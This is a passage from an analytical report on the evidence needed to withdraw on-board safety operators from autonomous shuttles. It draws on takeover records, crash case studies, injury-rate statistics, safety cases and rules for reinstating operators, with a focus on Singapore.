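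A collision with a divider avoids some of these difficulties because a divider doesn't react. The simulation still had to make assumptions about the phantom object and any traffic in the adjacent lane. In its statement, the LTA did not explain these assumptions and said only that the vehicle would "likely" have completed the manoeuvre. That is reasonable support for reviewing a procedure, but it would be weak support for withdrawing operators, which would require the same judgement about every takeover in the record.

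### Needed, unneeded and missed takeovers

With a good simulation, investigators can sort each event by what the operator did and what would otherwise have happened:

| | Harm would have followed | No harm would have followed |
|---|---|---|
| Operator takes over | Needed takeover | Unneeded takeover |
| Operator does not take over | Missed takeover | Ordinary driving |

A takeover that comes too late to prevent the harm counts as a missed takeover. In Punggol on 5 November 2026, an operator braked and steered away from a schoolgirl, according to The Machine Record's *A Grab autonomous vehicle nearly struck a schoolgirl*. That takeover appears to have been needed, while the January one probably wasn't.

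Investigators can use the classification to estimate the quantities in the harm relation. The total number of needed and missed takeovers, divided by distance, gives V, and the needed share of that total gives c. Investigators can find H by checking whether the operator caused each harmful event. Over a million kilometres, shuttle A would have nine needed takeovers, one missed takeover and two harmful events caused by operators.

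Small sorting errors can greatly distort the estimate of V because needed takeovers are rare. Suppose shuttle A's operators take over 1,000 times in that million kilometres and only nine takeovers are needed. If the simulation wrongly predicts harm in 1% of the others, it adds about ten false cases, and the estimate doubles from 10 to 20. If it wrongly predicts no harm in three of the nine, the estimate falls to 7. People would have to review each case in which the simulation predicts harm and a sample of the rest.

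A plain count of takeovers is much less informative, because it combines necessary and unnecessary takeovers and omits the times an operator should have taken over but didn't. A falling count may mean that the vehicle has improved, that operators trust it more, as on MultiCAV's second route, or that they have stopped paying attention. The new guidance in Punggol could also change the count without any change to the vehicle, so anyone comparing takeovers before and after January 2026 would need to allow for it.

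The takeover count becomes a worse measure of safety when it is used as a target. Suppose an authority will consider withdrawing the operator once a shuttle covers a certain distance between takeovers. The service company can reach that distance by improving the software, but also by encouraging operators to wait a little longer before they step in. Operators may do so without being told, because they know what their employer wants. At 25 km/h, the shuttle travels about seven metres in each extra second. Waiting eliminates unneeded takeovers but makes some needed ones come too late, so the figures improve while the risk to passengers rises. The authority can reduce this incentive by judging the company on needed and missed takeovers, and by never penalising an operator who stepped in unnecessarily but in good faith.

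### What 267 takeovers in Charlotte show

*UNC Charlotte Autonomous Shuttle Pilot Study* (Golchin, Grandhi and colleagues, 2024) analysed takeovers and other shutdowns of automated driving on a university campus in North Carolina. Between June and December 2023, a Navya shuttle made 825 trips and carried 565 passengers. It shared its 2.2-mile route with cars, buses, cyclists, e-scooters and golf carts, and its top speed was 12 mph (19 km/h).

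The reported total is 244 events, but the breakdown by cause adds up to 267, and the percentages use the larger figure. The last column below is an inference from the reported description of each cause.

| Cause | Events | Probable result if nobody had taken over |
|---|---|---|
| Junction with traffic lights | 119 | Shuttle stops at a green light |
| Other road users | 49 | Shuttle waits behind a vehicle it treats as an obstacle |
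| Vegetation | 24 | Shuttle stops for branches |
| Loss of positioning or mobile signal | 21 | Shuttle stops until the signal returns |
| Blocked shuttle stop | 18 | Shuttle waits outside the stop or can't leave it |
| Obstacle in the path | 13 | Shuttle waits |
| Fault or error code | 9 | Shuttle stays put |
| Something in an area where the shuttle must give way | 9 | Shuttle waits |
| Operator left the approved path | 2 | Unclear |
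| Vulnerable road user, trouble at a shuttle stop, weather | 1 each | Depends on the case |

Nearly all of these takeovers kept the service moving. Few look like last-second rescues, though Golchin and colleagues did not try to establish which would otherwise have ended in harm. By the definitions above, most were probably unneeded for safety. They still matter, because without an operator many of these situations would lead to a call to a remote supervisor or a stranded shuttle, and so might add to R. A shuttle that stops at a green light is also a hazard, because drivers behind it expect it to go.

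If every trip covered the whole route, the shuttle travelled about 2,900 km and had one such event every 11 km. At that rate, a million kilometres would produce over 90,000 events, and a simulation that wrongly predicted harm in 1% of them would raise about 900 false alarms. The real rate may have been higher, because the researchers removed events logged more than 50 feet from the route and kept signal losses only at junctions.

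The monthly event count only loosely tracks the quality of the automated driving. Events peaked at 59 in August, and problems with vegetation dropped sharply after the university trimmed the branches along the route. This drop does not necessarily mean the vehicle had become better at recognising leaves. The shuttle also became more dependable while people did more of the driving. By December, it was running for 96% of its scheduled hours, up from 76% in August, but the median share of time in automated mode had fallen from about 95% in July to about 85%.

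### Las Vegas, 2017

The shuttle in downtown Las Vegas collided with a truck-tractor on 8 November 2017, its first day of carrying the public. *Low-Speed Collision Between Truck-Tractor and Autonomous Shuttle, Las Vegas, Nevada*, a 2019 brief from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), gives a detailed timeline. Seven passengers and an operator, whose job title was attendant, were on board.

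A delivery truck was reversing into an alley. The shuttle detected it at 45 metres, began to slow at 30 metres and nearly stopped about 3 metres away, as its designers intended. The operator pressed an emergency stop button as a precaution when the shuttle was moving at less than 1 mph. The truck kept coming. The operator and passengers waved, and the operator struck the window to get the driver's attention. Eleven seconds after the shuttle stopped, the truck's front tyre hit it. Nobody was hurt.

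The emergency stop made almost no difference because the shuttle had already braked. Sounding the horn or backing away might have helped, but both required a hand-held controller, which was in a closed compartment at the end of the cabin. The operator considered switching to manual driving but had very little time, and the service company did not intend manual mode for emergencies. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the truck driver's reversing and his expectation that the shuttle would stop far enough away. It listed the operator's inability to take manual control in an emergency as a contributing cause. Afterwards, the company told its operators to keep the controller within reach throughout each trip.

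The operator saw the danger and had several seconds to act, but lacked the means. For this kind of event, c was close to zero because of where the company kept the controller. Withdrawing the operator would have changed little in this collision, but that is a poor argument for withdrawal, since an operator with a horn might have prevented it. The shuttle's maker could watch live video from its control centre in Lyon, but did not drive the vehicle remotely because network delay would have made that unsafe. An unstaffed shuttle would need to sound its own horn, and perhaps reverse when the road behind was clear.

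### Columbus, 2020

On 20 February 2020, a shuttle in Columbus, Ohio, braked suddenly at 7.1 mph (11 km/h), and a passenger slid from her seat to the floor. The shuttle had just left a pick-up point with two passengers and the operator on board (Inside Unmanned Systems, *EasyMile Autonomous Shuttle Operations Paused in U.S. After Minor Incident in Ohio*). A slight steering deviation had triggered the stop, according to Smart Columbus (2020), the city programme behind the service. The federal vehicle safety regulator then suspended passenger service on 16 shuttles from the same manufacturer, EasyMile, in ten states (Insurance Journal, 2020).

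According to Smart Cities Dive (2020), EasyMile called the braking "the safest response" and said that passengers sometimes fall in trams and underground trains too. Stopping at once would have been sensible if the steering really had been failing, but the braking itself harmed the passenger.

The stop was over almost as soon as it began, so the operator could not have cancelled it. At most, a warning to sit back and hold on might have helped. The later safety measures, seat belts and better instructions for passengers, therefore did not depend on quick reactions. Engineers also planned adjustments that would reduce sudden stops but not eliminate them.

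Columbus shows that the share of errors an operator catches depends on the kind of error. An operator may catch nearly every case of a shuttle edging out into a busy junction, because that takes a few seconds, but almost no cases of sudden braking. Sudden braking therefore appears in the supervised record at close to its true rate, and that part of the record is a fair guide to a service without an operator. Operators keep slow, visible errors out of the record by correcting them, so a shuttle with a record full of falls and minor bumps may have other faults too.

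### Gothenburg, 2026

On 25 May 2026, a tram ran into the back of an automated bus in central Gothenburg, about an hour after the bus began carrying passengers. The bus was a Karsan e-ATAK, an eight-metre electric vehicle larger than most shuttles. The Machine Record's *A tram ran into the back of Vy's autonomous bus in Gothenburg* summarises the internal investigation by Vy, the company that ran the service. The Swedish transport authority released the investigation in November.

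An amphibious tour bus was coming towards an automated bus. The operator on the automated bus braked lightly, but the automated driving stayed on. As the tour bus passed close to the centre line, the automated bus braked hard from 27 km/h and stopped in 2.84 seconds. A tram about 12 metres behind, travelling at 28 km/h, hit it at about 22 km/h. Nobody was seriously hurt, though some passengers went to hospital for a check.

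A rough calculation suggests that a gentler stop by the bus might have given the tram driver more time to react. The bus slowed at an average of 2.6 m/s², slightly above the 2.4 m/s² that the EU rules allow for ordinary braking with standing passengers. If it braked steadily, it travelled about 11 metres. Assuming the tram was 12 metres behind when the bus began to brake, the tram had about 23 metres in which to stop. Braking as hard as the bus, the tram would have had to start within 1.4 seconds. Braking half as hard, it would have hit the bus even if the driver had reacted instantly. If both vehicles had braked half as hard, the tram driver could have taken about 1.3 seconds to react and still stopped in time, assuming the tour bus left the bus room for a gentler stop.

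Vy had foreseen this kind of situation in its risk assessment. Its main safeguard was that the operator would take control in critical traffic situations, but the operator did not do so that day, according to magyarbusz.info's *Swedish Transport Authority Halts Gothenburg Autonomous Bus Project* (2026). The operator touched the brake, so they were paying at least some attention when they failed to take over. The vehicle had been running in the city without passengers since early March, so the company had more than two months to test how reliably operators took over in such situations, for instance by staging them on a closed track.

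Karsan's preliminary investigation found that the automated system had worked as designed and that the tram was following too closely. Vy agreed that the tram had probably left too little room but said the hard braking may have disrupted traffic. Insurers and courts need to establish fault, but V concerns whether harm will follow when the vehicle is left to itself. If a bus often brakes hard for oncoming traffic on a street with trams, trams will sometimes hit it, whoever is at fault.

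Ålandstidningen's *Självkörande buss krockade* (2026) reported on 3 July that the authority had revoked the permit. The authority had already found weaknesses in the vehicle's behaviour and in the operator's ability to intervene, and the collision showed that later modifications had not removed the risk. The regional transport company, Västtrafik, has since abandoned this part of the project. Its project leader said traffic in central Gothenburg is too complex for the current technology, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Göteborg gir opp selvkjørende buss*.

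### Attention over a long shift

Operators can catch an error only if they are paying attention, and people are bad at watching for things that rarely happen. In a 1948 study by the psychologist Norman Mackworth, people watched a pointer move round a dial in regular steps and reported its occasional double jumps. They missed about 15% of the jumps in the first half-hour and over a quarter after that. Psychologists have since found similar declines in many monitoring tasks.

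People also miss things simply because they are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in cluttered images. The searchers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

A shuttle operator's work is more varied than either task. Operators talk to passengers, watch real traffic and sometimes drive, which may keep them alert or distract them. So the laboratory percentages don't transfer directly, but the direction of the effect probably does. As the vehicle improves, dangerous errors become rarer and operators become more likely to miss the ones that remain. If V falls from 10 to 1 while c falls from 0.9 to 0.5, with H still at 2, the harm rate with an operator falls only from 3 to 2.5, of which the operator causes 2.

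In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a pedestrian while its operator was looking at a phone. The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber's supervision of its operators and its failure to guard against their complacency. The operator was alone in the car at night, without the passengers who might notice a phone on a shuttle, but the monitoring task was much the same.

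Shuttle companies could measure operators' attention directly. Reviewers at ComfortDelGro, for example, already check cabin video and could use it to record how often operators look away from the road and whether this changes over a shift. Airports test baggage screeners by inserting fake images of weapons among the real X-rays. Shuttle companies could similarly test operators in a driving simulator, planting vehicle errors at different points in a shift, to estimate c without waiting for a near miss.

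### Before and after withdrawal on the same route

The most direct evidence would come from running a shuttle on one route with an operator and then without one, changing nothing else. The service in Stavanger, Norway, comes closest to this. Another Karsan e-ATAK ran there with an operator for just over three years, on a 2.6 km route with traffic lights, roundabouts and a tunnel. The Norwegian road authority then approved service without the operator, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Norge får første selvkjørende buss i Europa* (2026).

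Other conditions change at the same time. The new route is considerably longer, someone still travels on board to help passengers and deal with unexpected problems, and the bus needs permission from a control centre to change lanes or overtake. The extra streets may therefore explain a rise in the collision rate, and the control centre may explain a fall. Gothenburg had the same model of bus and the same service company, yet one city was ending its trial while the other was dropping its operator. This is a good reason not to apply one route's safety record to another.

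If a service company slowed its shuttles as a precaution after withdrawing the operator, they might hit fewer things while the people around them faced more danger. *Assessment of Pedestrian Safety and Driver Behavior Near an Automated Vehicle* (Morris, Craig and colleagues, 2024) used field observation and driving simulation to study a slow shuttle in Rochester, Minnesota. It found that drivers near the shuttle were more likely to overtake, and to pass a vehicle that had stopped for someone at a crossing. It attributed this partly to the shuttle's very low speed and the queues behind it. A pedestrian struck by an overtaking car might never appear in the shuttle's own record, which could distort a comparison of safety before and after withdrawal.

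The driving software changes too, often because of what operators notice. ComfortDelGro's operators, for example, report when a vehicle is too hesitant at a junction, and engineers then adjust the software. A three-year record may therefore cover many versions, and the one that runs without an operator may account for only a small part of the recorded distance. Traffic varies with school terms, roadworks and the weather, and other drivers may grow used to the shuttle or lose patience with it.

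The timing of withdrawal also biases comparisons of safety before and after it. Authorities are likely to approve withdrawal after a period with few incidents, and some such periods are partly luck. The following year would then tend to look worse even if the operator's departure had made no difference.

A fairer trial would keep the route, speed limit, software version and control centre the same, and alternate between days with and without an operator. Harmful collisions would probably be too rare for a statistically reliable comparison, but hard braking, near misses and calls for help happen often enough. The results could help the authority decide whether to withdraw operators more widely, but the authority would need other evidence to justify the first day without one.

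## How much driving and testing justifies withdrawal

The most obvious evidence for withdrawing the operator is a long record of safe driving. Singapore's Ministry of Transport says the metrics that automated vehicles must meet on the way to driverless operation include "clocking sufficient distance". The rarer the harm the authority wants to rule out, the more distance is needed. Ruling out injuries would take many times the distance Singapore's shuttles have driven so far.

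### The rule of three

Suppose a fleet of shuttles has injuries at a constant average rate of λ per kilometre, each independent of the others. Over a distance D, the expected number of injuries is λD, and the Poisson distribution gives the chance of having none:

P(no injuries) = e^(−λD)

The higher the rate, the less likely a clean record becomes. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5% and solve for λ:

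e^(−λD) = 0.05

λD = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3

λ ≈ 3/D

If a fleet covers a distance D without an injury, the 95% upper bound on its injury rate is about 3/D, a result known as the rule of three. If the true rate were higher than this, the fleet would have less than a one in twenty chance of covering that distance without an injury. The true rate may be far lower, so the bound is not an estimate of it. The bound rises to about 4.7/D after one injury and 6.3/D after two.

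The LTA's first quarterly *Autonomous Vehicle Pulse Report*, published on 4 December 2026, shows that the country's automated passenger vehicles covered about 183,600 km from January to September without an injury. The upper bound on the injury rate is therefore 3 divided by 0.1836 million km, or about 16 injuries per million km. The vehicles also gave 35,600 rides, which puts the bound at about one injury per 12,000 rides.

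Showing that the injury rate is below an illustrative target of one per million km would take 3 million km without an injury, or about 12 years at the pace of those nine months. The pace is rising. Lianhe Zaobao's *陆交局发首份自驾车季度报告 今年来七起事故未造成人员伤亡* (2026) reports that automated vehicles of all kinds drove 98,700 km in the third quarter alone, more than half the nine-month total. At the third-quarter pace, it would take about eight years. A fleet of 240 passenger vehicles instead of today's 24 could cover the 3 million km in under a year, but the authority would have to allow the larger fleet before it had the evidence, and the service companies would have to pay an operator for every vehicle.

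A shuttle that is safe enough to meet the target can also fail this test by chance. If its true injury rate is half the target, it has only a 22% chance of driving 3 million km without an injury. Even at a tenth of the target, it fails about one time in four.

Deaths are rarer than injuries, so estimating their rate takes much more driving. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated that automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they were no deadlier than American drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12 years to cover that distance.

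### How the bound compares with ordinary buses

US transit agencies report bus injuries to the federal National Transit Database. In the years before the pandemic, they reported roughly four or five per million km, counting people inside and outside the bus who needed medical transport. At 4.5 per million km, an ordinary US bus fleet would expect 0.8 injuries over 183,600 km and would have a 44% chance of having none, matching Singapore's clean record. Full-size buses carry more people who can get hurt, so a fair target rate for an eight-seat shuttle would probably be lower and harder to demonstrate.

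The figure for Singapore's own traffic is lower. The Singapore Police Force's *Mid Year Road Traffic Situation 2026* (2026) reports 5,090 people injured in the first half of the year. Assuming the country's roughly one million vehicles average 17,000 km a year, that is about 0.6 injured people per million km. At that rate, ordinary traffic would cover the shuttles' distance without an injury about nine times in ten.

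The shuttles could therefore be much safer than buses or three times as dangerous, and the record would be consistent with either. It does rule out a disastrous rate with operators on board, such as 50 injuries per million km, which is useful to know in a service's first year.

### Whose kilometres they are

The rule of three assumes that every kilometre tests the same thing. The Singapore total mixes several companies' vehicles, and Wong (2026), in *Singapore AVs log 35,600 rides accident-free in 9M 2026*, gives the distance for each company. Applied separately, the rule produces much weaker bounds:

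| Company | Distance, January to September | Upper bound on injuries per million km |
|---|---|---|
| Grab | 123,000 km | 24 |
| ComfortDelGro | 54,500 km | 55 |
| WeRide | 3,500 km | 857 |

An authority deciding about ComfortDelGro's shuttles can learn little from Grab's driving records, because the two companies use driving systems from different developers. Combining Grab's records with WeRide's makes more sense, since WeRide supplies Grab's system, but the vehicles and routes may still differ.

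The operators matter even more, because the bound of 16 injuries per million km applies to the vehicle and the operator together. If operators catch 90% of the vehicle's dangerous errors and cause no harm themselves, then given the same record, the vehicle alone could cause up to 163 injuries per million km, or about one every 6,000 km. The bound after withdrawal is unknown until someone measures what share of these errors operators catch in Punggol.

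### Seven incidents and an "accident-free" headline

The Pulse Report lists seven incidents up to 3 December but gives distances only to the end of September, so an incident rate can be calculated only for the third quarter, which had three incidents. A subheading in Berita Harian's *Kenderaan Berautonomi* (2026) wrongly places all seven in the first nine months, which would give a rate of 38 incidents per million km.

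There were three incidents in the third quarter's 98,700 km, a rate of 30 per million km. With so few incidents, the 95% interval runs from about 6 to 89. The faulty calculation happens to give a similar rate because its mistakes partly cancel out. It includes four later incidents, which raise the rate, and the distance from the first half of the year, which lowers it.

Wong's headline calls the rides accident-free and the article reports zero accidents, which is correct only if "accident" means an injury. In two of the third-quarter incidents, according to Berita Harian, a driver ran into the back of an automated vehicle that had slowed to give way or check the traffic. In the third incident, the automated vehicle braked as it approached a green light, and two vehicles behind it had to brake too, without a collision.

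The distance figure covers nine months, but the list of incidents begins in July, so it omits January's collision with a road divider. Including that collision brings the total for the nine months to at least three.

The LTA found the automated vehicles not at fault in two of the seven incidents. *Seven autonomous vehicle incidents flagged in LTA's first report* (Lim, 2026) says authorities considered two incidents to be in breach of traffic rules. As with the tram in Gothenburg, though, a safety estimate should include every collision, whoever was at fault. Such minor events have no good human benchmark, because Singapore's police statistics cover only accidents that people must report and leave out many in which nobody was hurt.

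The four incidents in the nine weeks from October, after three in the previous thirteen, are weak evidence of a deterioration. If the daily rate had stayed the same, four or more of the seven would still fall in the later period about three times in ten by chance. The fleet may also have driven further in that period. The next Pulse Report, due by February 2027, should allow a better comparison if it gives the fourth quarter's distance. It would help even more if the LTA fixed a threshold for what counts as an incident and applied it back to January.

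### What Waymo's record can and cannot lend

Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026) reports that Waymo's cars drove more than 270 million miles (about 435 million km) without a driver through June 2026, roughly 2,400 times the distance covered by Singapore's shuttles. With this much driving, Waymo can compare actual crash rates instead of relying on the bound from a clean record. By Waymo's own analysis, its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Because nobody sat at the wheel, the figures already include any harm from stranded cars or remote staff, at least where it led to a crash.

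The record shows that automated vehicles can carry the public through mixed city traffic without an operator and injure fewer people than human drivers do. Shuttle authorities could likewise compare their vehicles with human drivers on similar roads instead of with a national average.

Waymo's crash rate, however, depends on Waymo's software, sensors, maintenance and remote staff. Another developer's shuttle with similar sensors may still misjudge a cyclist that a Waymo car would have seen. Crash statistics also leave out falls during hard braking, which matter more on a shuttle with standing passengers than in a robotaxi.

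Even Waymo's safety record does not fully apply from one place to another. The company plans to offer rides in Singapore, where traffic keeps to the left. Its American miles would be some evidence of safety there, but an authority would have to judge how much. A good average can also hide a weakness in particular conditions. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways in November 2026 after several entered a construction closure. A shuttle authority should therefore assess performance around roadworks, in heavy rain and during school hours separately.

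### Starting from more than zero

The rule of three gives the same result for a shuttle developed over ten years and a new prototype if both have driven the same distance without an injury. Bayesian methods avoid this because the assessor starts with a level of confidence based on other evidence, such as design reviews and track tests, and updates it as the shuttle drives further.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Xingyu Zhao and colleagues, 2020) applies conservative Bayesian inference to automated vehicles. The assessor makes only a limited statement, such as "I am 90% sure that this shuttle causes no more than 0.1 injuries per million km". The method then assumes the worst about everything the statement leaves open: a good shuttle is only just as good as stated, and a bad one has an injury rate only just above the target, where it takes the most driving to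 detect.

Let θ be the initial confidence, and keep the target of one injury per million km. After D million km without an injury, the confidence that the shuttle meets the target is

C = θe^(−0.1D) / [θe^(−0.1D) + (1 − θ)e^(−D)]

The distance needed to reach 95% confidence depends heavily on θ:

| Initial confidence | Injury-free distance needed | Time at Singapore's nine-month pace |
|---|---|---|
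| 50% | 3.3 million km | 13 years |
| 80% | 1.7 million km | 7 years |
| 90% | 0.8 million km | 3.4 years |
| 95% | None | None |

An assessor who is 95% sure at the outset needs no driving, so the amount of driving required depends largely on the initial confidence chosen. Because engineers tend to be confident about things they have built, an independent assessor should choose this figure and write it down with reasons before seeing the distance record. The authority should also check whether the decision would still hold with a lower initial confidence.

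Kilometres driven elsewhere can also serve as prior evidence. Suppose the same shuttle has driven 5 million km in another city without an injury, and the authority counts each of those kilometres as a fraction of a local one. Under a simple Bayesian model, counting them at 50% and adding Singapore's 183,600 km gives an upper bound of 1.1 injuries per million km. At 10%, the bound is 4.4. The right fraction depends on how closely the two cities match in their streets, weather and the behaviour of other road users. There is no formula for it, and people who know both cities may disagree about how well they match.

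### Scenario tests and simulation

Most kilometres are uneventful, so an assessor learns little from them. Scenario testing concentrates on the difficult situations. Engineers list the situations a shuttle may meet on its route, estimate how often each occurs, and test how often the shuttle fails in each. They then multiply each situation's frequency by its chance of failure and add the results to get the overall failure rate.

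Suppose a cyclist cuts in front of the shuttle once every 50 km, or 20,000 times per million km. If the shuttle hits one in 10,000 of these cyclists, this situation alone causes two collisions per million km. Showing that the chance of a collision is below one in 10,000 takes 30,000 test runs without a collision, since the rule of three also applies to test runs. At two minutes a run, that would take 1,000 hours on a track and cover only one kind of encounter in one kind of weather.

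The calculation assumes that the list is complete and the frequencies are right. Cameras along the route can supply the frequencies. Completeness is the bigger problem, because nobody can test a situation that nobody has thought of. A test library of cyclists, buses and children would probably not have contained January's phantom object. Supervised driving helps by revealing new situations, a benefit that the injury count does not capture. If operators keep reporting kinds of events that are missing from the list, it is not complete enough to justify withdrawal.

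Thousands of test runs are possible in simulation but not on a track. In *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles*, Shuo Feng and colleagues (2023) trained simulated road users to create dangerous situations more often than real ones do. They then weighted each result to account for how rare that behaviour is in real traffic, so that the estimate still applied to normal roads. This made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than simulating ordinary driving.

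Simulation does speed up testing, but its results depend on the model. If simulated rain scatters the sensors' laser pulses differently from real rain, a million wet kilometres in the simulator may be no guide to how the shuttle performs on a wet evening in Punggol. Calculating the weights also requires good data on how people behave, and data on how human drivers respond to each other may not describe how people treat a slow, hesitant shuttle. The company can check the simulator by using it to predict the results of a set of track tests and giving the predictions to the authority before anyone runs the tests. Agreement is weaker evidence if the simulation comes after the tests, because engineers can adjust a simulator until it matches the results.

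### Near misses

Near misses are much more common than injuries, so they provide enough data to analyze sooner. Engineers define them by measurements such as time to collision, the number of seconds before two road users would collide if neither changed speed or direction. They may count every encounter in which this time falls below, say, 1.5 seconds.

If one near miss in 200 led to an injury, a target of one injury per million km would correspond to 200 near misses per million km. A fleet at that rate would have about 37 near misses in 183,600 km, enough to estimate the rate to within about a third. The injury count over the same distance is zero, which gives very little information about the injury rate.

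The result then depends entirely on the 1 in 200 ratio, which is invented for this example. A real ratio usually comes from human driving, and automated vehicles may not share it. A shuttle that passes close to parked vans very precisely will record many harmless near misses. A shuttle that keeps generous distances from everything it detects, but occasionally fails to detect a person, would have few near misses and a worse injury rate.

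A count based on the vehicle's own logs also omits whatever its sensors missed. The public learned of a near miss with a schoolgirl in Punggol in November 2026 from a Facebook video, which *AV on trial in Punggol nearly hits girl* (Chen, 2026) describes. The video showed the vehicle turning left at a green light and not stopping before the crossing, while a woman pulled the girl away. The count should therefore include events recorded by roadside cameras or reported by the public. When a near miss ends well partly because a bystander reacted quickly, it was closer to an injury than the measured distance suggests.

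### Safety cases

None of these methods is strong enough to justify withdrawal alone, and an authority cannot simply add up their results. A safety case can combine them in a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, sets out what such an argument must address for a vehicle that drives without human supervision. It does not prescribe a minimum driving distance or a list of tests to pass.

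For a shuttle, the top claim might be that the service is acceptably safe on a given route, between given hours, with nobody on board to watch the driving. Narrower claims support it, for instance that the shuttle gives way to people on crossings, makes a safe stop when a sensor fails, and gets help to an ill passenger quickly. Each claim needs evidence. For the claim about crossings, this might be scenario tests, camera data showing how people use the crossings on the route, and a review of every takeover near one. The company also has to identify cases where the claim might not hold, such as a person in dark clothing at night, and show how it dealt with them.

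Under UL 4600, companies should keep checking the safety case once the service is running, using safety performance indicators. For example, if the safety case assumes that the shuttle loses its data link no more than once in 1,000 km, the company measures how often this happens. If the link fails more often than that, this part of the safety case has failed, even if no one has been hurt.

China is making safety cases compulsory under a national standard that takes effect in July 2027, according to the motoring commentary *自动驾驶技术的安全性如何？* (车市新探, 2026). The standard requires automated driving to be at least as safe as a competent and attentive human driver. Inspectors will examine the manufacturer's safety management, review the safety case and run their own confirmation tests. The standard also bars manufacturers from using vehicles already delivered to customers as a test fleet.

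The confirmation tests address the main weakness of a safety case, which is that the company with most to gain usually writes it. A long and well-organised document can persuade people of something false. A Royal Air Force Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, had a safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the safety case had missed the danger, partly because those involved assumed that an aircraft with thirty years of successful flying was safe anyway. People preparing a shuttle's safety case after years of uneventful supervised service could easily make the same mistake, so at least one competent reviewer should have the job of looking for flaws in its argument.

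### When the software or the route changes

All of this evidence applies to a specific vehicle, software version and route. Strictly, each new software version starts with no kilometres of evidence. If Singapore's fleets received four major updates a year, each version would cover about 61,000 km at the nine-month pace, and the lowest upper bound that driving could establish for any version would be 49 injuries per million km. A service that updates its software often therefore cannot prove through driving that any one version has a low injury rate.

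Instead, the company has to show that the new version is no worse than the old one. It can rerun the whole scenario library and replay past takeovers and near misses. It can also install the new software on shuttles without letting it control them, then compare its decisions with those of the version that is driving. This last method is good at finding differences between the versions, but it can't show how traffic would have reacted to the new software's driving.

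Comparing each version only with its predecessor can miss small losses in safety that add up. If every update made the shuttle 5% more dangerous and the tests were too coarse to detect it, 12 updates would make the shuttle about 80% more dangerous. The company should therefore also compare each new version with the one the authority originally approved.

The amount of retesting should depend on what a change could affect. New wording on the cabin screen needs a check that it has not affected anything else. A new detection model, a relocated sensor or a different braking limit can affect almost any situation, so the company should go back through most of the safety case. An authority can agree these categories of change with the company in advance to avoid disputes when an update is waiting.

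New routes raise a similar problem, because driving a fixed route provides evidence mostly about the places on it. A shuttle that has driven 183,600 km round a 12 km loop has passed each junction about 15,300 times. If it never failed at one of them, then by the rule of three its chance of failing there on any one pass is below about one in 5,000. That bound does not apply to a junction on an extension opening next month, which the shuttle has never passed.

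Singapore is already moving beyond fixed routes because, the LTA said in July 2026, they "cannot fully meet residents' diverse travel needs". The vehicle in November's near miss was testing a new route for Grab's planned on-demand service, according to CNA's *LTA directs Grab to pause some AV testing after near miss* (2026). One event can't show that new routes are more dangerous, but it is a good reason to test a shuttle on new streets rather than rely on its record on an old loop. An authority could approve withdrawal for the original loop but keep operators on every vehicle that uses the extension until it has separate evidence from the new junctions.

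### Putting the operator back

The evidence for withdrawal will always leave some doubt, so the decision is easier to defend if the authority can reverse it quickly. Singapore has already had to stop and restart supervised vehicles. ComfortDelGro's runs stayed suspended until 30 January, 13 days after the January collision, when the LTA lifted what Mothership's *Punggol self-driving shuttle bus hit road divider due to safety officer intervention* (2026) calls a safety timeout. In November the LTA told Grab to narrow its testing but let the rest continue. Lianhe Zaobao reported that by December the LTA was also prepared to pause tests at the site of an incident.

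An unstaffed service needs similar rules, written before the operator leaves. Afterwards the company will have cut its staff and the authority will have announced a success, and both will have reasons to see any one incident as an exception. The right response depends on the fault:

| What happens | Response |
|---|---|
| An injury, or a near miss with someone on foot | Suspend the route until investigators have reviewed the logs and video |
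| Repeated slow errors, such as edging out at a junction | Put operators back on that route |
| Sudden braking or swerving without cause | Take the affected vehicles out of service, because an operator would react too late |
| Slow answers or lost links at the control centre | Put operators back until the centre passes its drills again |
| A software or route change that affects the safety case | Run with operators, or without passengers, until the company has repeated the relevant tests |

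Injuries alone would be a slow trigger for bringing operators back. At the nine-month pace, a fleet that exactly met the illustrative target would expect about one injury every four years. It would still have a 22% chance of an injury in its first unstaffed year, so one injury would not prove that the fleet had missed the target. The chance of two in that year would be less than 3%, so a second would be strong evidence that it had. An authority should not wait for the second. It can bring operators back after the first as a precaution while investigators find out what happened, and say publicly that it has not yet reached a conclusion about the shuttle. Hard braking, near misses and late answers from the control centre would show a deterioration much earlier than injuries.

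Before ending a suspension, the company should identify the fault, show in tests that it occurs with the old software but not the new, and check that the repair has not broken anything else. It should not end the suspension merely because a fixed number of days have passed without the fault recurring. A month of driving at the same pace is about 20,000 km, and if the fault does not recur in that distance, the rule of three shows only that its rate is below about 150 per million km.

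Reinstating operators also requires vehicles that still have controls a person can use, and employees who have practised with them recently. A company that has let all its operators go can suspend the service after an incident, but it can't put operators back on board the next morning. Keeping a few operators in training reduces the savings from withdrawal.

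## How passenger confidence is measured

How safe passengers feel can differ from how safely a shuttle drives, so researchers measure confidence separately from crashes and takeovers, usually by asking people. In *Survey Research for Automated Shuttle Pilots*, a review for the US transport department, Machek and Peirce (2021) examined questionnaires from four pilots, held on a military base near Washington, an office campus in Berlin, a university campus in Florida and a park in Tallinn. They warn that people find it very hard to predict how they will feel about a product unlike anything they have used, such as a vehicle with no human operator.

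### Six things a survey may be asking about

Perceived safety is how safe a passenger feels from crashes and abrupt vehicle movements, while personal security is how safe they feel from other people on board. A passenger asked "Did you feel safe?" may have either in mind, so the Tallinn questionnaire asked about each separately, on a scale from 1 (very unsafe) to 7 (very safe).

The table gives a sample question for each of these two and for four other things surveys ask about. The statements on trust and comfort come from a driving simulator study by van Elburg, Gkentsidis and colleagues (2025), *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving*. The other questions are from Tallinn, lightly reworded.

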